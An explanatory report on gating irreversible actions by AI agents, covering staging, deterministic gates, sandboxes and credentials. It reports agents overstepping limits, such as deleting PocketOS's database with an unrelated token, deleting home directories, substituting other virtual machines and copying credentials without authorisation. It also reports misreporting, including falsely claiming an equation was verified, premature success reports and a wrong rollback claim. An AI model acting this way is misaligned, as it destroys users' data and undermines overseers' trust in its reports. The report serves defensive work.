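# Gating irreversible actions in AI agents: staging, verification, clarification and safe stopping

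## What makes an agent's action irreversible, and what is a gate?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search a database, edit files, send email or move money on someone's behalf. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and office work, where many mistakes are easy to fix. Others are hard to fix, such as an email that has reached its reader, a payment that has settled or a deletion that removed the only copy of a file. An action is irreversible if neither the agent nor its user can undo its effect without unreasonable effort or expense.

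Methods for gating irreversible actions restrict an agent only where people could not repair its mistakes. Much of the vocabulary comes from database engineering, which has dealt with half-finished work for decades. The methods concern agents doing legitimate tasks, where problems come from ordinary mistakes, well-meant steps beyond what the user authorised, or behaviour that varies between runs.

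### The agent loop

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer records by merging duplicates, fixing addresses and removing customers who have left. Software around the model puts this request into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of available tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow the same pattern. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, query a database, send a message or use some other service. If it produces a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message instead of another call, either to report that the work is finished or to ask the user something.

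The model acts on the customer database only by emitting text that names a tool and its inputs. Other software then carries out the call, so a check can be placed between the two steps. The loop can run hundreds of times before the user sees a message. In the customer-records job, the first calls only search and read. Later calls overwrite a phone number, merge "J. Smith" with "Jane Smith", delete 300 accounts with no recent orders, and finally email every customer whose address looks out of date. The loop handles all of these calls in the same way, though a mistake in the first calls is trivial and a mistake in the deletion or the emails may be permanent.

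### Four classes of effect

Reading a record changes nothing and needs no undo. For calls that do change something, four classes cover most cases.

| Class | What it takes to go back | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Changing a phone number after saving the old one; creating a file, which the agent can delete again |
| Reversible at a cost | A compensating action offsets the effect but does not erase it | Booking a ticket and cancelling it for a fee; charging a customer twice and refunding one charge |
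| Holdable until later | Nothing, as long as the effect is still waiting | An email in an outbox; a bank transfer awaiting release |
| Irreversible | No available action works at an acceptable cost | A payment that has settled; deletion of the only copy of a record |

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the first two classes by whether an action has an exact inverse or only a follow-up that leaves things acceptable. A refund returns the money, but the bank statement still shows both entries and the customer may have spent a day overdrawn.

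"Holdable" describes timing, so it overlaps with the other classes. An email can be cancelled without consequence while it is in the outbox, but it can't be recalled a minute after it is sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this difference, though its formal classes are finer than the four here. When an agent calls the email tool, the software holds the message and returns an acknowledgement that it is queued, so the agent can continue the task.

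Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues say the sender can make up for it with a correction. Mohammadi and colleagues treat sending as irreversible and hold the email. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in its strictest class, even where the sender can delete the stored message. The disagreement is about how much harm is acceptable, which depends on the message. A correction is enough if a reminder gives the wrong opening hours, but not if an email shows one customer's details to another.

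Zhai and colleagues attribute the limit to the tools rather than the model, since a better planner still cannot unsend an email. Their argument is mainly about users who change their minds halfway through a task. A more accurate planner might send fewer wrong emails, but it cannot prevent those changes of mind. They suggest adding cancellation functions to tools, making actions reversible by default and leaving irreversible steps until late in the task.

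### The class depends on the setting

A tool's name does not determine which class a call belongs to. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, keeps earlier versions of committed files. As the blogger Changkun points out, deleting a committed file from a Git repository is therefore reversible, while deleting the same file from cloud storage that keeps no versions is not. The second deletion is final unless a backup exists elsewhere. The command may look almost identical in both cases.

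Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a true restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent or its user must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A log that lists every deleted customer record may meet the first condition but fail the other two, for instance if only a database administrator can restore them and that person is unavailable.

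In their small experiments, on synthetic files and local programs, an apparent undo could fail to restore everything. After they closed a browser tab, unsaved text in a plain text box could be recovered in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tried but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor could not be recovered in any of the three. When they made a Git commit in the middle of a merge and then applied the documented undo, the files returned but Git lost its record that a merge was under way.

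An undo can also destroy work that came later. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a colleague edit another paragraph, and then restored the agent's starting copy. This erased both edits in every variant they tried. A procedure that merged the versions kept the colleague's paragraph, and it stopped without changing the file when both edits touched the same line. Similarly, if the company restored this morning's snapshot of the customer records at five in the afternoon, it would remove the bad merges along with every order and address that staff had entered since.

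Bindschaedler (2026) notes in *Rebooting Microreboot*, a paper on agents that repair failing computer services, that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. If the tidying agent wrongly marks an account as closed and the system notifies the customer, staff can reopen the account in seconds, but the customer has already read the message and may have taken her business elsewhere. An action that can be fully undone may therefore still deserve a check if it could do serious harm before someone undoes it.

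Sorting actions into classes therefore takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter. These figures are weak evidence of how often people would disagree, because one co-author was approving a model's suggestions. The reasons for the differences are more informative, and included assumptions about who might observe an effect and who could perform the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats calls to unclassified tools as irreversible.

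### A gate is not an instruction

A gate is a check that runs outside the agent's own reasoning and that an action must pass before it takes effect. It runs after the software receives a tool call and before the software executes it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls this point the execution boundary and describes it as the only place where enforcement is possible. Telling the agent "Never delete an account without asking me" is not a gate, because the instruction becomes part of the prompt and only influences what the model does next.

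Anthropic draws the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can write standing instructions in a file that the model reads at the start of each session, but the company warns that it can't guarantee strict compliance. It tells users who need to block an action regardless of what the model decides to write a hook, a small script that runs at a fixed moment, such as just before a tool call. In an example from Anthropic's guide to hooks, the script compares the path of the file Claude is trying to edit with a list of protected files. If it finds a match, it blocks the edit and returns the reason to Claude, which can then try something else.

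An agent can break an instruction that is still in its conversation, even when nobody is trying to make it do so. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a case much like the customer records. A user asks an agent to clean an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email, and the agent complies. After a long stretch of unrelated, harmless conversation, the user asks it to resume cleaning without repeating the rule. The researchers wrote 103 such scenarios and ran each five times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs when the latest request restated the rule, and in 12.4% when the rule appeared only earlier in the conversation. It behaved safely with the reminder and unsafely without it in 11.5% of matched pairs, compared with 6.8% to 9.1% for four other hosted models. Newer models may well do better.

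Shen and colleagues then added a system with two layers. The first finds earlier rules relevant to the new request and reminds the model of them, and the second checks each proposed action against those rules before it runs. With both layers in place, GPT-5.5 produced no violations across 103 scenarios, though the true rate could still be two or three percent. The result also doesn't show how much the gate contributed, since the reminders alone would have removed many of the failures. The gate can only enforce rules that the first layer finds, so if that layer misses the user's rule about deletions, the gate cannot apply it.

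Without a gate, such failures can be silent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines agents whose tools accept calls that company policy forbids, such as cancelling a booking that does not qualify for cancellation. The tool carries out the request and no error appears in the record, so the job appears successful to the agent and to anyone skimming its log.

A gate may be a fixed rule, a second model or a person, and all three make mistakes. A gate's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. After a gate blocks an action, the agent may find no other way to do what the user wanted, or it may reach the same bad result by another route. For this reason, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, separates the safety of single actions from the safety of a whole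 task.

### Propose, stage, check, then commit or abort

A gate that sees one tool call at a time has little information for judging whether the call is right. For example, "Delete account 4417" could be correct or a mistake, and nothing in the call settles the question. Many systems therefore collect a task's proposed effects before any of them take place. In the customer-records job, the sequence would be as follows.

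1. The agent proposes changes by making tool calls as usual.
2. The software stages them, which means preparing the effects where someone can inspect or discard them. It applies the merges to a copy of the records, puts the 300 accounts on a deletion list and leaves the emails in an outbox.
3. A check examines the staged result. Does every merged pair still have one complete record? Does any account on the deletion list have an unpaid invoice? Is 300 a plausible number?
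4. If the check passes, the software commits: the copy replaces the live records, the deletions run and the emails leave. If it fails, the software aborts, discarding the copy, the list and the outbox.

The check should look at the data rather than the agent's account of what it did. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *Task-State Governance* that agents frequently report success too early. In their system, a separate model inspects fresh screenshots before a task counts as done.

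Some effects can't wait until the end. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The agent needs real reservations to know the trip is possible, so the software makes them at once and holds only the email. If the flight falls through, the software aborts by cancelling the other bookings, possibly for a fee, and discarding the email. Commercial deployments use simpler versions. The consultant CJ Combs, interviewed for IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), set up an agent that files a cleaning company's job reports as new or updated records. A wrong choice could overwrite a good record and distort payouts, so Combs added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary buffer.

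The system can consult the user at two points. The first is before the agent proposes anything, when the request is ambiguous. "Customers who have left" might mean those who closed their accounts or those who have not ordered for a year, and only the company knows which. The agent loop already lets the model end its turn with a question. The second point is the check, where the gate can show the staged result to a person. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can approve a call, veto it or escalate it. Under the escalation policy, the software looks for the user's consent in recent messages, and if it finds none, it drops the call and asks for a yes or no. The two kinds of question are not interchangeable, because someone who agreed that inactive accounts should be removed has not yet seen the list of 300 names.

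### Why variance matters more when there is no undo

Run-to-run variance is how much an agent's actions or results differ when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For example, given the same customer records and the same request, an agent may merge the right records in one run and merge those of two different people named Smith in the next.

Suppose one run in twenty goes badly. If the company can undo everything, it inspects the result, discards the bad run and starts again. On average it needs about 1.05 runs for each good one, so the unreliability adds roughly five percent more computing and some checking. If the bad run deletes the only copy of the records, the nineteen good runs cannot restore them. Kang and colleagues similarly say that one irreversible mistake can wipe out hours of correct work, and that no later reasoning by the agent repairs it.

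Repetition makes this worse. According to Shen and colleagues, if the chance of a violation at each opportunity is at least ε, even if none has occurred so far, then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent that tidies the records every week with a 5% risk each time has about a 93% chance of at least one bad run in a year. Halving the weekly risk to 2.5% lowers the yearly risk only to about 73%. A gate that misses 10% of dangerous actions would cut the weekly risk from 5% to 0.5% and the yearly risk to about 23%, assuming that each bad run depends on one dangerous action.

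Under the formula, a violation is practically certain over an unlimited number of opportunities if the risk stays above some floor, or at least does not shrink too quickly. Shen and colleagues point out that if the risk is always positive but falls fast enough, a violation may never happen. This might be the case for an agent whose operators fix each weakness as it appears, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

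Variance also makes it less useful to try the job on a copy first. An agent that fails on one run in twenty passes a single rehearsal 95% of the time, and ten in a row about 60% of the time. If the company then has the agent redo the work on the live records, that run still has a 5% chance of failing. It is safer to check the rehearsed result and commit that same result, as staging allows.

Even when an action can be undone, somebody has to notice the mistake while the undo still works. If an agent merges the records of two customers named Smith, nobody may notice until one of them complains about the other's invoice, and by then the backup from that week may be gone.

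## How have AI agents come to do damage that could not be undone?

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, and Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own the following week.

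### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes an agent doing a routine task in a test environment, where programmers try out changes away from real customers. The agent found that a login or key did not match what the system expected. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

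To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to give commands to an online service. The agent looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that he did not know it gave access to the whole Railway account. The agent used the token in a single web request to delete the volume, which held the live production database, and Railway's servers carried out the request at once. According to Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old.

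The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and confirms the request, the token on the user's machine, the token's account-wide access and the immediate deletion. Crane's account is the only source for the credential mismatch and the reason for the deletion, and it relies partly on text the agent wrote afterwards.

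### Where a gate would have stopped it

A gate at any of four points would probably have prevented the loss.

| Point in the sequence | What happened | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a credential | The agent took a token from a file unrelated to its task | Block any use of credentials that the user did not supply for the task |
| Choosing a token | The token worked on everything in the account | Issue a token that works only in the test environment |
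| Running the command | The request went out without anyone's approval | Require a person's approval for any request that deletes remote data |
| Receiving the request | Railway deleted the volume immediately | Hold the deletion for a period, or require confirmation from a person by another route |

The agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, so a filter that looked only for the names of well-known deletion commands would have let the command through. To catch it, a gate would have had to check the contents of the request.

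Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to do this. According to Abdelwahab, users could create tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but the creation process didn't make clear which to pick. None of the token types he describes limits its holder to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. If the volume belonged only to production, a token limited to the test environment would have protected it. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, believed that the test and production environments shared the volume, in which case that token might not have helped.

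Crane also wants destructive requests to require confirmation. Others on Hacker News objected that the agent would have answered "yes" itself, but Crane had already specified a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. One of his suggestions, a code sent to someone's phone, would meet that requirement if the agent had no access to the phone. Another, typing the volume's name, would not, because the agent could look the name up.

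The delay is the simplest of the four because nobody has to judge whether a request is sensible. Railway already held volume deletions for 48 hours when people made them through its dashboard, the web page for managing accounts, but not when programs requested them. A Railway employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about another customer who lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to requests from programs. Crane noticed his loss within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him ample time to stop the deletion.

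PocketOS had written safety rules in the agent's instructions, and Crane concludes from their failure that such rules are only advice. In *Bad Vibes*, Goudet Alvim (2026) harshly criticizes Crane's post, accusing him of blaming software for his own company's decisions. These points can both be true. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and Railway let anyone who held that token make instant, permanent deletions.

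### How much of the data came back

Reports differ because the situation changed over the weekend. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that he had restored a three-month-old backup with significant gaps, and that after more than 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes the situation at that point, and Techzine also reported that data from recent months could not be fully recovered.

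Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, quotes Crane as writing on Sunday 26 April that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane to the same effect dated 27 April, a difference that time zones could explain. Abdelwahab, in a post that ABC dates to Tuesday 28 April, writes that the customer is back up "with all their data". On Wednesday 29 April Cooper confirmed to ABC that the restoration took 30 minutes from the time he and Crane made contact.

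Crane, the founder, and Railway, the host, agree that the data came back. Crane had already contacted lawyers and so had little reason to exaggerate Railway's success. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer sets up any backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

For about two days, though, PocketOS could not undo the deletion. Recovery depended on staff at another company, who had told the customer in the forum thread that the same kind of deletion was permanent. The restoration also came too late to help the people who turned up on Saturday to collect a car.

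### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane published the reply as a confession, and many news reports repeated the word.

The model wrote this text afterwards, in a conversation that contained the safety rules, the deletion and an angry user's question. An admission of guilt is a likely reply in that setting, whatever led to the deletion. Unless the conversation still held the reasoning the model produced before it acted, the model had no record of its motives and, like an outside reader, could only suggest an explanation from the log.

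Goudet Alvim goes further, writing that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard. That seems too strong, since parts of the reply can be checked. For instance, the log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. It is much harder to check the agent's stated reason for the deletion, which was a guess that it would affect only the test environment.

The agent also overstates its fault when it admits in its reply to violating every principle it had been given. The rule it quotes forbids destructive Git commands that the user has not requested. Deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command, so the agent did not break that rule as written.

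An agent's own account of the damage can be wrong. In an earlier case from July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent admitted to "panicking" and told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, would not work. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised caution about the PocketOS details for similar reasons. A log of what the agent read and ran before the deletion would be better evidence than anything it wrote later.

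### Home directories, virtual machines and 48,000 files

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6, a document describing the model's safety tests, on 9 July 2026. Users of Sol, the most capable version, soon complained of lost files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* collects three of their accounts. Investor Matt Shumer said the agent had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Developer Bruno Lemos said it had cleared a live database by running destructive tests against it. Joey Kudish, also a developer, said it had finished his task correctly and then begun a clean-up he hadn't requested. During the clean-up, he said, a second agent received a wrong path and started deleting his home directory, though he had backups.

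On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, confirmed part of this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened in full access mode, without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can touch) or a second model reviewing the agent's actions. The model tried to point $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder. It then deleted $HOME, which Sottiaux called an honest mistake. The setting still pointed to the user's own files, so the command deleted those.

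Sottiaux's explanation fits the lost home directories but not Lemos's database, where the alleged fault was a test run against the wrong system. OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but unacceptable even in an unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

OpenAI also changed the software. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a Codex update of 16 July blocked more forms of forced deletion. In August Renascence, summarising The Decoder's reporting, wrote that deletion commands now check their target first, and that OpenAI had closed off a way for users to enter full access mode unintentionally. Some of those affected may therefore not have chosen to run without protection.

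Before these complaints, OpenAI had already disclosed a related problem in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which includes an automated monitor's summaries of incidents inside the company. In one, a user authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find them where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

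In another summary, a job could not read its files in cloud storage, so the agent searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied some to another machine to get the job running. The user had asked it to keep the work going but had not authorised moving credentials. In a third summary, the agent wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified when it knew this was untrue. This is another reason to distrust agents' accounts of their own work.

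The third case, involving Claude Code, is only an allegation. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that the agent had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The developer later deleted the post, so the details survive mainly in news reports. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for eleven repairs to software for analysing stock-options data and told the agent to work only on copies. Ten repairs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned out the test copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was meant to delete.

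The deletion also destroyed the file versions stored in the project's Git repository, which was on the same computer, so Git could not restore the committed files. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that Claude Code's built-in undo would not have helped, because it tracks changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not files deleted by shell commands. Reddit commenters mostly blamed the developer for keeping no remote copy.

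### Four causes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions.

An overeager agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user authorised. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misunderstands what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as its own. Planted instructions, usually called prompt injection, are commands that an attacker hides in a file, web page or tool result to divert the agent from its task. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote around the time of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not see this last cause in practice, but this may not hold for later models or those of other companies.

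Anthropic illustrates its gate with examples adapted from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. In another, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

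Anthropic attributes the incidents in its log to overeagerness, but "cancel my job" is close to an honest mistake, because the user did want a job cancelled and the agent may have picked the wrong one. One way to tell the two causes apart is to ask whether the user would have approved the action if the agent's assumptions had been true. Nearly anyone would approve deleting a temporary folder, so the agent that deleted a home directory, thinking it was a temporary folder, made a mistake. By contrast, the user who named three virtual machines had not agreed to delete any others.

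| Case | Status | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Railway confirms the deletion; the agent's reasons are unconfirmed | Overeager action, made worse by a mistake about what the volume held |
| GPT-5.6, home directories | OpenAI confirms "a handful" | Honest mistake |
| GPT-5.6, Lemos's live database | Alleged | Honest mistake |
| GPT-5.6, Kudish's clean-up | Alleged | Overeager action, then a mistaken path |
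| GPT-5.6, virtual machines | OpenAI published the incident | Overeager action |
| Claude Code, 48,218 files | Alleged, in a deleted post | Honest mistake |
| "Clean up old branches" | Anthropic published an adapted version | Overeager action |
| "Cancel my job" | Anthropic published an adapted version | Overeager action or honest mistake |

None of these accounts points to planted instructions or to a model with a goal of its own. This classification is based on what the agents did and what their users and developers wrote, so it could be wrong in any single case. OpenAI similarly attributes most of its own coding agent's misbehaviour to eagerness to finish the task, combined with an assumption that whatever the user has not clearly forbidden is allowed.

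The cause affects which gate would help. Anthropic argues that the defence is to block the action whatever caused it, but a gate has to recognise the action first. For an overeager action, it is enough to ask whether the user requested it, which the user can usually answer at once. An honest mistake can pass that check. If Codex had asked "Delete the temporary folder?", a careful person might well have said yes. The gate would have had to show the person which folder $HOME pointed to.

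### What the reports can't tell us about frequency

These reports can't show how often such damage occurs, because they describe failures without counting the times agents did similar work safely. Dramatic losses also attract attention, while people who restore a backup may never mention it. The reports overlap too, since many outlets retold the same few posts. OpenAI used the phrases "a handful" and "extremely rare" but did not give the number of sessions needed to calculate a rate.

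The companies' internal figures do not show how often this happens either. To test its gate, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Anthropic says the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label it. The same tests used 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but these were collected separately, so dividing 52 by 10,000 would not give the rate of overeager actions.

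To compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed the openings of past internal coding sessions to each model, using a simulator in place of real tools, and had a monitor grade what the model did next. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, although OpenAI says the absolute rates stayed low. OpenAI suspects that part of the cause is Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. Its staff use those settings widely, so the results are a poor guide to how often outside users encounter such actions, and OpenAI warns against reading them as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

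## What can permissions, sandboxes and fixed rules prevent?

If a coding agent mistakenly tries to delete a user's home directory, the operating system can block the command without anyone working out what the agent intended. It needs only a rule about which folders the agent's commands may change. Such limits take little effort to apply because nobody has to judge each action. They work well against damage outside the permitted area but do little to prevent mistakes inside it, which require more specific rules.

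### How Codex limits what an agent can touch

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for Codex, describes two layers of control. The sandbox determines what the agent's commands can do, such as where they can write and whether they can reach the internet. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask the user. Codex runs a command without asking if the command stays inside the sandbox, and asks if the command needs to go beyond it.

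In mid-2026, Codex by default kept network access off and let commands write only to the project folder and temporary folders. It also kept a few places inside the project read-only, including the `.git` folder, where Git stores earlier versions of the files. OpenAI recommended these settings for folders under version control. For other folders, where there may be no earlier version to restore, it recommended a read-only mode in which the agent must ask before editing anything.

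The operating system enforces these limits. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, they also apply to any program the agent starts, such as Git or a test runner. Limiting only the agent's own editing tool would not be enough, because agents do much of their work by launching other programs.

These defaults would probably have stopped several of the known losses. A home directory lies outside the project folder, so the deletion would have failed, which fits OpenAI's finding that such deletions mostly happened with the sandbox off. The PocketOS agent ran in a different tool, but it deleted the database with a web request, which would have been blocked until the user approved it if network access had been off. In the alleged Claude Code case, a read-only `.git` folder would probably have preserved the file versions stored there.

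Inside the project folder, the agent can still destroy work that nobody has committed to Git, and a larger writable area exposes more work. OpenAI (2026) has published part of the configuration its staff use, which makes the `~/development` folder writable. The agent then doesn't have to ask each time it moves between projects, but a mistaken deletion in one project could reach all the others. Administrators rule out full access, and staff cannot override that.

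Codex also sorts commands by how they begin. A rule can let a command run outside the sandbox without asking, make Codex ask each time, or forbid it. OpenAI says the strictest rule applies if several match. At OpenAI, the agent may list and view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking. A list of forbidden deletion commands would probably have missed the web request at PocketOS. Users also sometimes write allow rules that are far too broad.

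The sandbox restricts only commands run on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers a newer version of these controls that was still in beta, lists the browser and connections to outside services among the things that need separate controls. An agent usually sends emails and issues refunds through such connections, so even a strict sandbox would not stop it from emailing the wrong customer.

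### Credentials and tool labels

When an agent acts on an outside service, its credential limits what it can do. The security principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. The PocketOS token violated this principle because it worked on the whole account. By contrast, OpenAI issues a key for the computer where an agent's tools run, and that key can only connect the computer to OpenAI's service.

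Access can also be limited in time. The cloud version of Codex makes passwords and keys available while it sets up the work environment, then removes them before the agent starts, so the agent can't misuse them.

The service that receives a request checks the credential, so the credential's limits hold even if the agent runs without a sandbox. But users can choose only from the types of access the service offers, and Railway offered no token limited to one kind of operation.

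Tool labels are much weaker. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to describe its tools to an agent. The project's blog lists four yes-or-no labels that a tool can carry (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One marks a tool as read-only, and another marks whether its changes are destructive or only add something. The cautious default is to treat a tool without labels as able to make destructive changes.

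The standard does not guarantee that labels are accurate. The service that provides a tool sets its labels, and the project tells developers of agent software not to trust labels from untrusted services. Enforcement is up to the agent software. Codex, for example, always asks the user before calling a connected tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. But a destructive tool could run without that question if its developer had wrongly labeled it harmless.

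Even an accurate label may not show whether an action can be undone. A developer could fairly mark an email-sending tool as non-destructive because it only adds a message, but nobody can take back a sent email.

| Limit | Who sets it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Writable folders, network access | The user or an administrator | The operating system and a network filter |
| Allowed and forbidden commands | The user or an administrator | The agent software, before it runs the command |
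| What a credential permits | Whoever creates it, within the service's options | The service that receives the request |
| Tool labels | The developer of the tool | Nothing, unless the agent software acts on them |

### Checking a change against the records

A credential that lets an agent cancel airline bookings lets it cancel any of them, including those the airline's policy forbids cancelling. Software has to check the records to tell which cancellations are allowed. A deterministic gate is ordinary code that does this before a call changes anything. It uses no model and always reaches the same decision for the same call and records.

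Suppose an airline lets customers cancel if they booked within the past 24 hours, bought a refundable fare or have insurance that covers the reason, but never after any flight in the booking has departed. A customer writes that she booked this morning and wants to cancel.

1. The agent calls the cancellation tool with her booking number.
2. Before the tool runs, the gate loads the booking from the database. She booked three days ago, on a non-refundable fare, without insurance.
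3. The gate tests the booking against each condition and rejects the call.
4. The agent receives the reason in place of the tool's usual result. It can explain the refusal to the customer or offer to change the flight instead.

The gate doesn't have to decide whether the customer is lying or has misremembered, because it never looks at the conversation.

*Reason Less, Verify More* tests four such gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. A second model plays the customer, and the software scores each run by its final state. The benchmark's cancellation tool does not enforce the policy itself. One gate applies the cancellation rule, and the others cover baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers and edits to records the agent had not yet read.

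| Agent and measure | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, estimated chance that five runs all succeed | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

GPT-4o-mini is an old, cheap model, and newer models have overtaken GPT-5.2 too, so the gains might be smaller today. However, GPT-5.2 still triggered a gate in 43 of 250 runs. The replication in the second row used new random seeds but the same 50 tasks, so it shows that the gain is stable on those tasks, not that it would carry over to others.

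Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked the agent at least once. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change in the remaining tasks was small enough to be due to chance. It isn't clear how much the block itself contributed, since the agent also learned from the reason given for it. The researchers didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

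The gates differed greatly in accuracy, even though the same people had written them all from the same policy. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks stopped changes that the correct solution makes. When the researchers removed one gate at a time from a set of five, success fell when they removed the cancellation gate and rose when they removed any one of the others. An operator would therefore need to test each rule separately before relying on it.

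In these tests, a call went ahead if the gate's own code crashed. This is called failing open, and it keeps a bug in the gate from stopping legitimate work. Failing closed, which means blocking the call when the gate fails, seems better for calls that nobody can undo. Codex fails closed on macOS: it doesn't run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits.

Some tools already check whether an action is allowed. The retail tools in τ²-bench reject forbidden cancellations with an error, and adding gates there did not help. The success rate on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance and that the researchers attributed largely to a bug in a gate. An operator who controls the tool can therefore build the rule into it instead of adding a separate gate.

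Not every blocked agent recovered. On one airline task, the agent kept getting the same rejection from the gate and failed all five runs.

### Actions that go wrong without an error

In 78% of the airline failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls this a silent failure, in which an action takes effect in the wrong way or place without any signal. In a clean failure, the software refuses or cannot apply the action, and the agent finds out and can try again.

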